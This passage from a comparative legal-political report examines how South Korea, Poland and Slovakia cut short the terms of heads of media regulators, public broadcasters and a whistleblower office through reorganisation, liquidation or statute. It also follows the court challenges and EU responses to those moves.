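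By then the KCC had been closed for two weeks. An order suspending the law would have had to revive it, restore its chair and take back staff who already worked elsewhere. A court that acts before a closure only has to keep the institution in place, as Slovakia's constitutional court did when it suspended a law against that country's whistleblower office. Londa Toloraia in Georgia at least got an answer to her request before her office closed. The four days in Lee's case made an effective injunction almost impossible. South Korea's Constitutional Court also seldom grants injunctions. The one it granted in October 2026 was only the thirteenth since its foundation, according to 오마이뉴스's *헌재, 이진숙 국감 제척 제동... 그러나 '본인 관련 의혹'은 국감 못 한다* (2026).

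Reaching the full bench shows only that the three judges did not unanimously reject the petition at the first stage. Some challenges to reorganisations fail at that stage. In February 2026 a panel dismissed senior prosecutor Kim Sung-hoon's complaint against the law abolishing South Korea's Prosecutors' Office because it saw no possibility that the law had infringed his basic rights, according to Financial News' *Constitutional Complaint by Sitting Prosecutor Over Law Abolishing Prosecutors' Office Dismissed* (2026). Kim objected that prosecutors would lose their power to investigate, whereas Lee could point to a specific period in office that the law had taken from her.

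It is unclear whether the court has ruled on her petition or the injunction. Her term ran out in August 2026, so a later judgment could declare Article 4 unconstitutional but could not let her serve the months she lost.

### Six months without a quorum

President Lee Jae-myung filled his two seats with Kim Jong-cheol, who became chair, and Ryu Shin-hwan. The new commission then had as many members as the old one, but it could not make decisions because four members had to attend.

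The Assembly voted on two more nominees on 26 February 2026. It approved the Democratic Party's candidate, Ko Min-soo, by 228 votes to 17, but rejected the conservative People Power Party's candidate, Cheon Young-sik, by 124 to 116, according to *야 임마” “與, 또 뒤통수”…국힘 몫 방미통위 추천안 부결 충돌* (구, 2026). A Democratic Party spokesperson said Cheon had published columns that defended insurrection and justified martial law, which Yoon had declared in December 2024. The party had allowed its members a free vote, and most voted against him. Hungary's new majority would use the same power to refuse an opposition nominee that autumn.

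Ko's election left the commission with six of its seven members. It held its first full meeting about six months after its launch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Holds First Plenary Session in Six Months*. Kim Jong-cheol urged the Assembly to fill the seventh seat, Digital Today's *First full meeting of broadcast media communications commission approves reauthorisation* reported. The reform was meant to fix a paralysed regulator, but the new commission was unable to act for about as long as the KCC had been during Lee's suspension. If the law had transferred Lee to the new commission, she would have had only about four months of her term left by that meeting.

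The commission renewed licences for 150 stations at its first meeting with a quorum and had dealt with 86 items within two months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting, Media and Communications Committee in Full Operation for Two Months*.

### What happened to the earlier board appointments

On 8 May 2026 the commission approved detailed rules for choosing the directors and presidents of public broadcasters. The rules also specify which academic societies and lawyers' organisations may nominate directors, according to 스포츠월드's *방송3법 후속 입법 의결…공영방송 개편 본격화*. Giving outside groups a role could weaken the parties' control over the boards, but the commission can still influence which groups take part because it sets the conditions. The rules implement amendments to three other broadcasting laws, so this change did not depend on closing the KCC either.

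The rules let a union that represents most of the relevant staff at a broadcaster name the staff representative on the broadcaster's programming committee. Two commission members, Lee Sang-geun and Choi Su-young, wanted to remove that clause because it could concentrate power in one union, but the other four kept it, SBS's *방미통위, '방송 3법' 시행령 의결…편성위 노조대표 유지* reported.

In July 2026 the commission cancelled one of its predecessor's appointments to the MBC foundation. The KCC had dismissed the foundation's chair, Kwon Tae-seon, in 2023 and given the seat to Kim Sung-geun that August, almost a year before Lee took office. A court later found Kwon's dismissal unlawful. In April 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court recommended that the commission cancel Kim's appointment and that Kwon drop a related lawsuit, according to Money Today's *Broadcast Media and Communications Commission Cancels Appointment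 of Kim Sung-geun* (2026). The commission agreed that defending the appointment had no practical benefit. It was therefore settling a case that its predecessor had in effect lost, as any regulator might have done. The decision did not affect the directors whom Lee and her vice-chair had chosen in July 2024.

Those choices were still causing disputes in October 2026, when Lee sat in the Assembly for the People Power Party. The committee that audits the new commission and the public broadcasters voted to exclude her from the whole audit because it would cover her own decisions. On 21 October the Constitutional Court unanimously suspended part of that exclusion, so she could question her successors at the next day's hearing, but not about her own work as chair or the board appointments that the KCC had made with two members.

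## Poland's public media put into liquidation

In December 2023 a new Polish government replaced the heads of the state broadcasters and the state press agency within nine days, without passing a law. The governments of Hungary, Spain and South Korea had acted through legislation. Poland's coalition had a majority in parliament too, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the defeated party, could veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes three fifths of the votes in the Sejm, the lower house. The culture minister instead used the state's rights as shareholder and put the companies into liquidation. At the end of 2026 they were still in liquidation and still operating.

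### How Law and Justice took control

The defeated conservative party, Law and Justice (PiS), had itself twice ended broadcasting officials' terms early, each time within months of winning an election.

The first case, in 2005, concerned the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT), which regulates radio and television. The constitution requires the council to safeguard freedom of speech, the right to information and the public interest in broadcasting. Politicians and the public had criticised it during that year's election campaigns, according to Quimbee's *Modifications to the Composition and Functioning of the National Broadcasting Council*. A law of 29 December 2005 cut the council from nine members to five, ended all current members' terms at once, and let Poland's president appoint its chair.

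The Constitutional Tribunal ruled on the law on 23 March 2006. It held that a constitutional body must be able to work without interruption, and that parliament had interrupted the council's work without a sufficient constitutional reason (Masłowska 2006, *Constitutional Tribunal on the Amendment of the Broadcasting Act*). But it added that nobody has an "acquired right" to a public office, so the former members might not be able to use the breach to challenge the loss of their seats. The EU's highest court later took a stricter view in András Jóri's case.

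Only the new chair lost her post through the ruling, because the Tribunal found that the constitution gave the president no power to appoint her. The council then could not work properly, since some of its functions required a chair. According to Masłowska's *Amendment of the Polish Broadcasting Act* (2006), Parliament changed the law on 25 April so that the members would elect their own chair, which they did in May. The case shows that a constitution can protect a body from abolition while still allowing an ordinary law to cut short its members' terms.

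PiS returned to power in 2015, and an act of 30 December that year cut short the terms of the management boards of the state television company TVP and Polish Radio and let the treasury minister choose their successors. Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights (2016), challenged the shortened terms before the Tribunal.

Before the judges ruled, parliament moved the power of appointment to a new National Media Council, created by an act of 22 June 2016. The Sejm elects three of its five members, and the president chooses the other two from candidates proposed by the largest opposition groups. The council appoints and dismisses the boards of TVP, Polish Radio and the press agency PAP, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Trzymiesięczny paraliż Rady Mediów Narodowych. Wszystko przez areszt*. Members serve six-year terms, which end early only on death, resignation, a final conviction for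 an intentional crime, or a false declaration about past work for the communist secret services.

In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal held in *The Act amending the Broadcasting Act* (2016) that parliament could not exclude the Broadcasting Council from choosing the public media companies' boards. The legal journal IRIS Merlin concluded that parliament would have to amend the rules again. The National Media Council nevertheless kept its power over the boards and still had it ten years later.

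### Nine days in December 2023

PiS lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and a coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in December. According to Notes from Poland (2024), an English-language news site, TVP had become a mouthpiece for PiS during the party's eight years in power, and a prominent figure at the station admitted to "worse propaganda" than under communism. The coalition had promised to end this, but members linked to PiS held three of the five seats on the National Media Council, and the Sejm had elected two of them only in 2022.

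PiS members of parliament expected an attempt to bypass that council and applied to the Constitutional Tribunal. On 14 December the Tribunal ordered the state not to change the companies' boards before a hearing on 16 January. The order also barred any step towards liquidation, according to a document published by the Sejm.

*Public media still in crisis after two years of liquidation* (KRRiT, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable of what followed. KRRiT, the Broadcasting Council, opposed the takeover from the start and later withheld licence-fee money from the companies, so its judgments need more caution than its dates. At 10.13 p.m. on 19 December the Sejm adopted a resolution on restoring the impartiality of public media. The resolution stated the opinion of one house and did not change the law, so it did not need Duda's signature. Shortly before midnight the culture minister, Bartłomiej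 Sienkiewicz, acting as shareholder, dismissed the boards of TVP, Polish Radio and PAP.

The next morning TVP's news channel went off the air, and the main news programmes did not appear that day. That evening a presenter told viewers they would get "clean water" instead of "propaganda slop". Tomasz Sygut replaced Mateusz Matyszkowicz as TVP's president. PiS politicians staged a sit-in at the company's headquarters, according to International IDEA's *Minister of Culture overhauls management of state media* (2023).

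On 23 December Duda announced that he had vetoed a budget law containing 3 billion zloty for public media. He refused to fund what he called illegally seized companies, Radio Kraków's *Szef MKiDN* reported. On 27 December Sienkiewicz put TVP, Polish Radio and PAP into liquidation, citing the lost funding. The 17 regional radio companies also went into liquidation.

Duda issued his veto in response to the dismissals, and Sienkiewicz cited it as his reason for a second and more effective step, liquidation. The reason was plausible, because a company that loses most of its expected income may have to close. But Sienkiewicz also said that the owner could withdraw the liquidation at any time, which suggests that he did not intend to close anything.

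### How a liquidation replaces a board

Liquidation normally ends a company's existence. The shareholders resolve to dissolve the company and appoint a liquidator, who replaces the management board. The company adds "in liquidation" to its name and applies for an entry in the court register. The liquidator completes outstanding business, collects debts, sells the assets and pays the creditors. The court then removes the company from the register.

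The broadcasters' liquidation stopped after the entry in the register. The state owns the shares, and the culture minister acts as the shareholders' meeting, so one person could pass the resolution and choose the liquidators. Each company remained the same legal person and kept its licences, contracts and employees. When Radio Lublin went into liquidation, it told listeners that its broadcasting had not changed (Radio Lublin, *Likwidacja Radia dla Ciebie. Jest decyzja sądu*, 2024).

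Liquidation differs from the other forms of refounding because it creates no successor body. Slovakia, for example, passed a statute in 2024 that replaced its public broadcaster with a new institution. In Poland the old company kept operating, and only the people with authority over it changed. Liquidation also needs no transitional provision, since company law transfers the board's powers to the liquidator.

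A Polish liquidator has no fixed term, and the shareholder can dismiss them at any time. The change therefore left TVP's leadership with less legal protection from the government than before. In the Hungarian and Spanish mergers, by contrast, the new officials received protected terms.

### Why liquidation looked safer than dismissal

Both of Sienkiewicz's steps relied on the Commercial Companies Code, which allows a shareholders' meeting to dismiss a board member and to dissolve a company. Article 26 of the Broadcasting Act applies the code to public broadcasters, subject to the special rules in Articles 27 to 30 of the act.

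Article 27 of the act gives the National Media Council the power of dismissal and sets the conditions for using it. A special rule like this ordinarily takes priority over a general one, so a minister could hardly rely on the code to do what the act reserved for the council. By 10 January 2024 a registry court had refused to accept TVP's new management for this kind of reason.

The act did not expressly mention liquidation, so Sienkiewicz could argue that no special rule replaced the general code. Experts saw this as less questionable than the dismissals, according to Notes from Poland.

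The two steps differ only on a literal reading of the law, which prohibits the first but not the second. If Article 27 is read for its purpose, both steps defeat it, because each lets a minister remove a board that the law had put outside ministers' control.

### The Tribunal's judgment of 18 January 2024

The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against both steps in *Public radio and television broadcasters* (2024), with one dissent. Its reasons reflect the same difference in the text. On dismissals, the judges held that Polish law contained no rule letting the shareholder dismiss a public broadcaster's board, so they saw no need to strike anything down. They also held that decisions based on such a rule had no legal effect.

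They conceded that the wording of Article 26 did not rule out liquidation, but held that this omission was itself unconstitutional because it contradicted the rest of the act and so broke the principle of a democratic state ruled by law. The act obliges the minister to set up broadcasting companies and requires them to exist and perform their public tasks continuously. If the shareholder could dissolve them, no company would be left to provide the service the act requires.

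According to the Tribunal, Adam Bodnar, the prosecutor general and justice minister in the new government, had argued in the proceedings that liquidating public broadcasters "requires amending the statute". The Tribunal was therefore citing one minister's argument against another minister's action.

The government could answer that the service never stopped, apart from the interruption in December, so the liquidation did not produce the gap that worried the judges. But if the liquidators intended to wind the companies up, their plan conflicted with the act's requirement of continuous service. Otherwise, the liquidation was a way to replace the boards, a decision the act had given to the National Media Council.

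### Why the government rejected the ruling

Sienkiewicz said on the same day that the judgment had "no legal significance". According to Notes from Poland (2024), he objected to the five-judge panel. One of its members, Jarosław Wyrembak, was a so-called doubler, a judge PiS had put in a seat for which the previous parliament had already lawfully chosen someone else. The ministry also disputed the presiding judge Julia Przyłębska's appointment as head of the Tribunal. Two others, Krystyna Pawłowicz and Stanisław Piotrowicz, were former PiS MPs who had worked on changes to the media law they were now interpreting. Sienkiewicz pointed out that Polish and European courts had already found that the Tribunal was no longer a legitimate court.

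The objection to Pawłowicz and Piotrowicz is strong even if one accepts the Tribunal in general, because judges should not rule on a law they helped to make. Even if all the objections are valid, the Tribunal may have read the act correctly. But if a panel was not a lawful court, its reading is not binding, and another court has to decide the question again.

No court has resolved the dispute in a way that all sides accept. On 18 November 2026, three chambers of the Supreme Court resolved that the Tribunal's rulings are binding even if the government does not publish them, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Co z 85 nieopublikowanymi wyrokami TK?* (2026). The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, replied that the resolution bound no court because judges appointed through a politicised procedure had taken part in it (Rzeczpospolita's *Żurek*). The resolution changed little for the January 2024 judgment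 because the official journal had already published it.

### Registry officials reach opposite conclusions

The outcome of the dispute then depended on the courts that keep the company register. A court official called a referendary first decides whether to make an entry, and the company can contest a refusal. The companies had applied separately, so different officials considered the same legal question.

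| Date in 2024 | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By 10 January | TVP | Refusal to accept the management installed in December |
| By 12 January | Four regional radio companies, including those in Warsaw and Kraków | Liquidation registered |
| 22 January | Polish Radio | Registration of the liquidation refused |
| In the same week | TVP | Registration of the liquidation refused |
| End of January | PAP | Liquidation registered |
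| By mid-February | All 17 regional radio companies | Liquidation registered |
| 8 April | TVP | Liquidation registered |

The decision on PAP came from the same Warsaw court as the two refusals a week earlier, Notes from Poland reported. The refusals did not bring back the old boards. The culture ministry said the decision on Polish Radio had no legal effect, according to Radio Lublin's *Sąd rejestrowy nie wpisał likwidacji Polskiego Radia do KRS* (2024). The minister's appointees therefore ran the company while the legal dispute continued, as the successors in Georgia and South Korea had worked while courts considered their predecessors' complaints.

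When TVP's entry finally appeared in April, Sienkiewicz wrote that "the steamroller does not argue with the asphalt". His ministry said the entry proved that the Tribunal's judgment had no legal significance. That claim went too far, since a registry court decides about one company and cannot settle the standing of a constitutional court. Krzysztof Lyszyk, a commercial lawyer, said more carefully that the great majority of courts had accepted the liquidations, but that on balance the courts had ruled against the earlier dismissals. Polish Radio was then the only company without a final decision.

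### Three years in liquidation

The liquidation was supposed to last until parliament passed a new media law. The ministry published a draft on 8 December 2025, almost two years after the takeover. According to Do Rzeczy's *Miała zakończyć chaos w mediach publicznych. Ustawa ugrzęzła między resortami* (2026), the draft would abolish the National Media Council and enlarge the Broadcasting Council from five members to nine. The Broadcasting Council had nine members until PiS reduced it in 2005. If the sitting members stayed, enlarging the council could change its majority without ending anyone's term.

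Under the draft, candidates to run the public media companies would have to win a competition. They could not have belonged to a party in the previous five years or been politically active in the previous ten. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, welcomed the rules on appointments but warned about funding, according to Advanced Television's *EBU urges safeguards for public service media in Poland* (2026). The draft fixed public funding at 2.5 billion zloty a year for ten years, so inflation would steadily reduce its value.

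In July 2026 Prime Minister Tusk stopped work on the draft. RMF FM's *Ustawa medialna podzielona. Cienkowska ma gotowe przepisy, czeka na zielone światło Tuska* (2026) cites a report by the news site Onet that he feared losing control over what public media broadcast. People around Tusk said instead that the president would veto any good change anyway. Karol Nawrocki had succeeded Duda in 2025 and was no friendlier to the government. The finance ministry also objected to the cost. By November the culture minister, Marta Cienkowska, had divided the draft into three smaller bills, but Tusk had not approved them.

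Until a law passes, the companies depend on ad hoc government funding. In 2026 TVP received almost 2 billion zloty from a budget reserve in five instalments, and the finance minister decided on each one after consulting a Sejm committee. Sygut, who still led TVP, estimated that it needed about 2.2 billion for the year, according to Lupa.cz's *Poláci chtěli od ledna zrušit televizní poplatky. Kvůli průtahům se nejspíš zvýší* (2026). An editor whose employer needs the finance minister's approval five times a year has a reason to avoid offending the government, even if nobody gives instructions. The payments also weaken the original reason for the liquidation, because the state did find money for TVP.

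The Broadcasting Council added to this dependence by postponing the companies' licence-fee payments in January 2024 and later tying them to a final court decision on each liquidation. Administrative courts found that withholding the money was a gross breach of the law, according to a Senate resolution quoted in Radio Zachód's *Karol Nawrocki zablokował rozwiązanie KRRiT po odrzuceniu sprawozdania przez parlament* (2026). Interia Biznes' *Media publiczne w likwidacji. KRRiT ujawnia, ile dostały z abonamentu* (2026) reported that the council was paying again by 2026 and transferred 291 million zloty in the first half of that year.

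Polish law has a regular procedure for ending the terms of all Broadcasting Council members, which requires both houses of parliament to reject the council's annual report and the president to agree. It has succeeded only once, in 2010. The houses rejected the reports for 2024 and 2025, but President Nawrocki refused his consent both times. Requiring all three decisions protects the members well as long as the president and parliament come from opposing camps.

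### The body that could have chosen new boards

The coalition eventually won control of the National Media Council. The Sejm removed the council's chair, Krzysztof Czabański, in 2024 and that December elected Wojciech Król, a member of parliament from Tusk's party, to the vacant seat. This ended the PiS majority, according to RMF FM's *Wojciech Król został nowym przewodniczącym Rady Mediów Narodowych* (2024). Król became chair, promised to reverse some of its earlier decisions, and said the plan was ultimately to abolish the council.

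From then on, the government's allies held a majority on the body that the Broadcasting Act names. They used it to appoint supervisory boards at the regional radio companies. They had not done so for TVP or Polish Radio by November 2026, when the court register still listed two PiS-era members of TVP's supervisory board, as RMF FM's *Paraliż Rady Mediów Narodowych. „Król wielokrotnie proszony był o rezygnację”* reported.

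By then the council could not meet. Only its chair can call a meeting, and a court had placed the chair, Król, in custody at the start of the month after prosecutors charged him. He had refused to give up the chair, and he kept it because custody is not among the grounds for losing a seat. Those grounds were kept narrow to protect members from politicians.

Another seat was due to fall vacant on 10 December, and the statute required the president to fill it with an opposition candidate. PiS proposed Czabański, the chair whom the Sejm had removed. His appointment would have given the opposition a majority, but it needed Tusk's countersignature. A government source told RMF FM that Tusk would not allow the council to start resisting him again (*Karol Nawrocki przegapił termin ws. Rady Mediów Narodowych*).

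### Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act

EU law now protects the heads of public broadcasters as well as telecoms regulators and data protection supervisors. The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), a regulation, has generally applied since 8 August 2025. Article 5 requires states to ensure that public media are editorially and functionally independent and impartially provide a plurality of information and opinions. The final wording is much more precise than the original proposal, according to an analysis published by the CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism.

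States must choose the head or management board of a public broadcaster through an open and transparent procedure, using criteria set in advance. Their terms must be long enough to secure the broadcaster's independence. A state may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, when they no longer meet the conditions for the job that national rules set beforehand. It must justify the decision and notify them first, and they must be able to challenge it in court. Article 5 also requires adequate, sustainable and predictable funding.

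Sienkiewicz acted 20 months before these rules applied, so they don't determine whether the takeover was lawful. They would make a similar takeover much harder, because neither disagreement with a broadcaster's politics nor a shortage of money means that its officeholders no longer meet the conditions for doing their jobs.

Article 5 does not mention liquidation, so a government could claim that it had dissolved a company and dismissed nobody. The EU court rejected reorganisation as an excuse in the cases of Jóri and the Spanish telecoms regulators. It has good reason to reject liquidation as an excuse too when the company keeps running, but it has not yet ruled on such a case under Article 5.

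The continuing liquidation is also hard to reconcile with the article. A liquidator who is chosen by a minister without a competition, has no fixed term and relies on irregular grants does not meet most of the article's requirements. Cienkowska used this argument inside the government, telling Tusk's office in September 2026 that EU rules required the new law as soon as possible.

### Whether irregular means can restore a captured broadcaster

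Tusk's government held that it needed radical measures to depoliticise public media. On this view, fixed terms deserve no respect when they protect people who run a broadcaster for a party. PiS had itself ended the previous boards' terms in 2015, and the Tribunal had ruled in 2016 that the Broadcasting Council must have a role in choosing their successors. The legal remedies went through the National Media Council, the presidency and the Tribunal, which PiS or its allies still controlled. Following procedure would have left TVP as it was, perhaps until after the next election. Hungary's new majority made a similar argument when it removed the Media Council's members in 2026.

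Duda replied that a Sejm resolution cannot override a statute. The Broadcasting Council (KRRiT), itself a party to the dispute, objected the day after the liquidation began. Its *Position of the National Broadcasting Council of December 28, 2023* (2023), signed by four members, cites Article 7 of the constitution, which allows public authorities to act only on the basis of the law and within its limits. PiS had ignored similar objections while in government, which makes its politicians less credible advocates of the principle but does not refute it.

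Criticism from the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish civil rights organisation, is harder to dismiss as partisan. The foundation argued that public media must be independent of politicians, and that a minister who dismisses their managers violates this principle, whoever the managers are. Even if the minister frees a broadcaster from one party's control, the broadcaster then depends on the minister until some other rule protects it.

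The conservative legal organisation Ordo Iuris argued instead that a right-leaning TVP had added to pluralism because the private channels leaned left. Mandiner's *Így einstandolta Donald Tusk a lengyel közmédiát* (2026), which reports the claim sympathetically, cites a 2023 poll in which 70 percent of voters for PiS and its allies relied mainly on public television for news, compared with about 1 percent of voters for Tusk's party. The poll shows that TVP served one political camp, and such a divided audience is hard to reconcile with the impartiality that Article 5 now requires of each public broadcaster.

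The poll also helps to interpret the Broadcasting Council's main evidence of harm, which is that TVP's news channel had 73 percent fewer viewers in November 2025 than two years earlier. The council blamed the takeover, and the shutdown of the signal probably did drive people away. But many of the old viewers had presumably watched because they liked the old politics, so their departure is weak evidence that the new programmes are worse. Still, the reformed broadcaster no longer reaches many of the people who heard only one side before.

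The case for acting irregularly was strongest in December 2023, when the government had no obvious lawful route. It weakened a year later, once the coalition's allies had a majority on the National Media Council and could have chosen boards under the statute. It is weaker still if Onet's report about Tusk's motive is right, because a prime minister who delays a law to keep influence over broadcasters is no longer repairing their independence. A veto was likely, but passing the bill would at least have made the president answer for blocking it.

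Sienkiewicz could also have limited his own power from the start by holding an open competition for liquidators instead of choosing them himself, or by committing to withdraw the liquidation by a fixed date. Either step would have made the claim of an emergency more credible without much hindering the reform.

The next parliamentary election is due in 2027. If PiS wins it while the companies are still in liquidation, its culture minister can replace every liquidator on the first day, because liquidators have no fixed term.

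## Slovakia's public broadcaster and whistleblower office

Prime Minister Robert Fico's government has twice tried to abolish and recreate a Slovak public body by ordinary statute. In 2024 it replaced the public broadcaster, Radio and Television of Slovakia (RTVS), and the director-general, Ľuboš Machaj, lost his post. In December 2025 parliament voted to replace the Whistleblower Protection Office, which would have ended the term of its chair, Zuzana Dlugošová. The Constitutional Court suspended the law two weeks before it was due to take effect, so she stayed in office. Parliament repealed the law in March 2026, while a €590 million payment from the EU was on hold.

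### RTVS becomes STVR

Parliament had elected Machaj to a five-year term in 2022. The governing coalition accused RTVS of political bias, and in June 2024 it passed a law replacing the broadcaster with Slovak Television and Radio (STVR). The law abolished the RTVS Council and the director-general's post, so Machaj lost about three years of his term.

The media monitoring group MEMO 98 wrote in *Čierny deň pre RTVS* ("A black day for RTVS") that the coalition had no real arguments, and referred readers to the decisions of Slovakia's media regulator. It also complained that there had been no expert debate and that the coalition had cut short the debate in parliament.

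Even if RTVS was biased, replacing its leaders would help only if the new ones were more independent. The government and parliament appointed STVR's council in 2025. According to the European Parliament's resolution *Rule of law, fundamental rights and misuse of EU funds in Slovakia* (May 2026), every member was a nominee of the ruling coalition, and this was reflected in the choice of director-general and in significant pressure on staff over editorial content.

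Forty-six opposition members of parliament challenged the law in a petition dated 1 July 2024, *Návrh na začatie konania o súlade právnych predpisov a pozastavenie účinnosti zákona* (2024), and asked the Constitutional Court to suspend it. On 9 October the court declined to suspend the clauses that had removed Machaj and the old council. Those clauses had taken effect on the day the petition arrived, and the law treated the posts at STVR as new, so a suspension would not have reinstated the former officeholders.

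The case continued without them, and on 11 February 2026 the court asked the EU's highest court whether the STVR law was compatible with the European Media Freedom Act. The act's rules on dismissing the heads of public broadcasters began to apply 13 months after Machaj lost his post, so the answer is unlikely to help him, though it may affect how Slovakia chooses STVR's leaders in future.

### A watchdog over employers, including the police

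The Whistleblower Protection Office protects employees who report crime or other serious wrongdoing. A prosecutor grants them protected status in criminal cases, and the responsible authority does so in administrative ones. Once they have this status, their employer needs the office's consent to dismiss them, transfer them or take similar steps against their will. Employees without this status who suspect retaliation for a report have 15 days to ask the office to suspend the employer's decision. The office must suspend it unless the employer shows that the decision had nothing to do with the report.

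These rules also bind ministries. The office fined the interior minister, Matúš Šutaj Eštok, for unlawfully reassigning three whistleblowing police officers, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Government Abolishes Whistleblower Protection Office, Alarming EU and Civil Society* (2025). It had already sanctioned him once for suspending protected officers without consulting it. His ministry then proposed the law that would have closed the office.

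The government had already sent parliament an almost identical set of changes to the whistleblower law in December 2023, before the latest fine. It argued that people, mainly police officers, were overusing or abusing protected status. It withdrew that bill in February 2024 and said it would return to the subject through the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the prosecutor general, Maroš Žilinka (2026), in *Stanovisko generálneho prokurátora Slovenskej republiky*.

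The complaint has some basis. A police commander who needs an outside body's consent to move an officer has less control over the force, and some officers may seek protected status to avoid ordinary discipline. But prosecutors grant that status in criminal cases, so replacing the head of the office would not make it harder to get. A government that thinks the status is too easy to obtain should change the conditions that prosecutors apply.

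### One new task and a temporary head

The December 2025 law created an Office for the Protection of Victims of Crime and Whistleblowers. On 1 January 2026 it was to become the old office's legal successor, with all its rights and obligations, and to take over compensating crime victims from the justice ministry. The same transitional provision ended the posts of the old office's chair and vice-chair on that day. The speaker of parliament would appoint a temporary head to serve until the first chair was elected, and the law set no deadline for that election.

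The chair's term is seven years. Dlugošová had become the first chair in 2021, so she would have lost more than two years.

Spain could say that eight presidents could not all lead one merged regulator. In Slovakia, victims' compensation came from a ministry and did not bring a second head to the new office, so Dlugošová could have led the enlarged office until her term ended. The opposition called the reform a formal renaming combined with a change of leadership. That description omits the compensation work but fairly describes what would have happened to the office's existing tasks.

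The law would also have required prosecutors and administrative authorities to keep checking whether a protected whistleblower's report met the legal conditions and had been made in good faith. An employer could have prompted such a check by supplying relevant information, so a ministry could have asked prosecutors to reconsider the protection of an employee who had reported it.

The government defended the speed of the reform by saying it had to prevent further harm to the dignity of victims and whistleblowers. The opposition objected that the government had never explained why merging the two tasks would prevent such harm, though one office for both groups might have served victims well. The new office would have had to start handling compensation about three weeks after the vote. Grajcarová reports in *Constitutional Court Suspends Law Replacing Whistleblowers Protection Office* that when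 the court suspended the law, the interior ministry said the suspension was only temporary and it was confident the judges would find the law constitutional.

### Passing the law in less than three weeks

Slovak law allows a fast-track procedure only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to basic rights or security, or the risk of considerable economic damage. Žilinka found no legitimate reason for urgency and noted that coalition members had not claimed there was one in the debate.

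| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2025 | The government approves the bill and requests the fast-track procedure |
| 8 December, 7.59 p.m. | Coalition members submit a long amendment |
| 9 December | Parliament passes the law |
| 10 December | Opposition members petition the Constitutional Court |
| 11 December | President Peter Pellegrini vetoes the law |
| 12 December | Parliament overrides the veto |
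| 17 December | The Constitutional Court suspends the law |
| 18 December | The official collection of laws publishes it |
| 30 January 2026 | The European Commission opens infringement proceedings |
| 4 March | The cabinet agrees to repeal the law |
| 17 March | Parliament repeals it |

Dlugošová asked to speak to parliament's constitutional committee, but its members refused. The coalition closed the debate on 9 December while dozens of members were still waiting to speak. The previous evening's amendment had removed several points that Žilinka had criticised, so the objections had some effect. The amendment also left parliament less than a day to consider the final text.

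AP reported that 78 members of the 150-seat parliament voted for the law. President Pellegrini, usually an ally of Fico, asked parliament to drop it entirely. Overriding a presidential veto takes 76 votes, a majority of all members, so the coalition could do it alone, unlike Poland's coalition.

### Suspending a law before its publication

The opposition petitioned the Constitutional Court the day after the first vote, before the president had decided whether to sign the law. The petition needed the support of 30 members of parliament, a fifth of the total, and had 63. The court accepted it for full review and suspended the entire law in an order of 17 December, *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2025).

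The judges explained in the order why a few weeks' delay would have mattered so much. Most laws apply again and again, so a court can stop a bad one after it has come into force, but a clause that abolishes an institution has its full effect as soon as it comes into force. They reasoned that if they could not suspend such a clause beforehand, they could not review it effectively, as had happened with RTVS.

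But the law was still unpublished on 17 December, and Slovakia's constitution forbids the court to review bills. The judges held that a bill becomes a law once parliament gives it final approval. After the override, nobody could change the text, and only publication remained. The court had reasoned the same way in February 2024, when it suspended amendments to criminal law, and it cited similar German decisions from 1952 and 2012. A petition in the last days of June 2024 might therefore have saved Machaj's post, although the judges would have had very little time.

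A suspension becomes binding only when it is published in the official collection of laws, which is a weak point of the method. The court said that whoever publishes the collection has a constitutional duty to print the order before the law takes effect. Polish governments have left some of their Constitutional Tribunal's rulings unpublished. In Slovakia the suspension worked as intended, and the office stayed open in January.

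Under the constitution, the court may suspend a law whose application could endanger basic rights, cause considerable economic damage or have another serious and irreparable consequence. The court stressed that suspension seriously interferes with parliament's powers and that politicians who lose a vote should not use it to gain time. It then compared two possible mistakes. If it let the law apply and later struck it down, the rules would change and then change back within a short period. If it suspended the law and later upheld it, the rules would change only once, but later than parliament had planned.

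In the past, the court had not suspended a law just because it changed an official's legal protection. In 2020 it left in force an amendment that added a ground for removing the president of the Judicial Council, because the council's members would still have had to vote for the removal. The December law required no further decision to remove Dlugošová.

But her term was a secondary reason for the order. The judges gave more space to whistleblowers who had reported wrongdoing under one set of rules and might now lose their protection under another. They also cited the difficulty of restoring an abolished office and doubts about how parliament had passed the law. They did not decide whether parliament could lawfully end a seven-year term early. The order therefore helps another official in her position obtain a suspension, but it is little guide to whether that official would win the case.

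### What a later judgment could not have restored

The suspension of the law kept Dlugošová in her post, so no successor gained a competing claim to it. By the time courts ruled on the removals of András Jóri and Londa Toloraia, other people already led the bodies that had replaced theirs.

The office's files also stayed in place. They contain information about people who reported their own employers, and the opposition warned that transferring them immediately to a politically chosen temporary head would increase the risk of unauthorised access. A later judgment cannot make a whistleblower's leaked name secret again, although it can reinstate an official or award compensation.

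While the case was pending, until March, Dlugošová knew that the judges might lift the suspension and that her post would then disappear. Such pressure can produce prior compliance, but there is no sign that it did here. She kept criticising the law in public, and when the European Commission opened its proceedings, she said that Slovakia could have avoided them by listening to experts, according to SITA's *Slovensko sa mohlo vyhnúť konaniu o porušení práva EÚ* (2026).

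Suspension also has a drawback, because judges stop an elected majority before deciding that it did anything wrong. This does little harm when the old body works, as the whistleblower office did, because that body can carry on. Suspension would have done more harm in South Korea, where it would have prolonged the old broadcasting regulator's deadlock.

### The €590 million payment

EU bodies objected before the law passed. On 28 November 2025 the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, wrote to the Commission that the changes might conflict with the rule of law, affect current cases retroactively and weaken the protection of EU money. The Commission also warned about ending the leadership's mandate early, according to TASR's *Predsedníčka ÚOO Z. Dlugošová sa stretla s eurokomisárom M. McGrathom* (2026).

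On 30 January the Commission sent Slovakia a letter of formal notice for breaching EU rules on whistleblowers, although the law was not in force. Such a letter is only the first step towards a court case. In Jóri's case, the court ruled nearly two years after the Commission sued.

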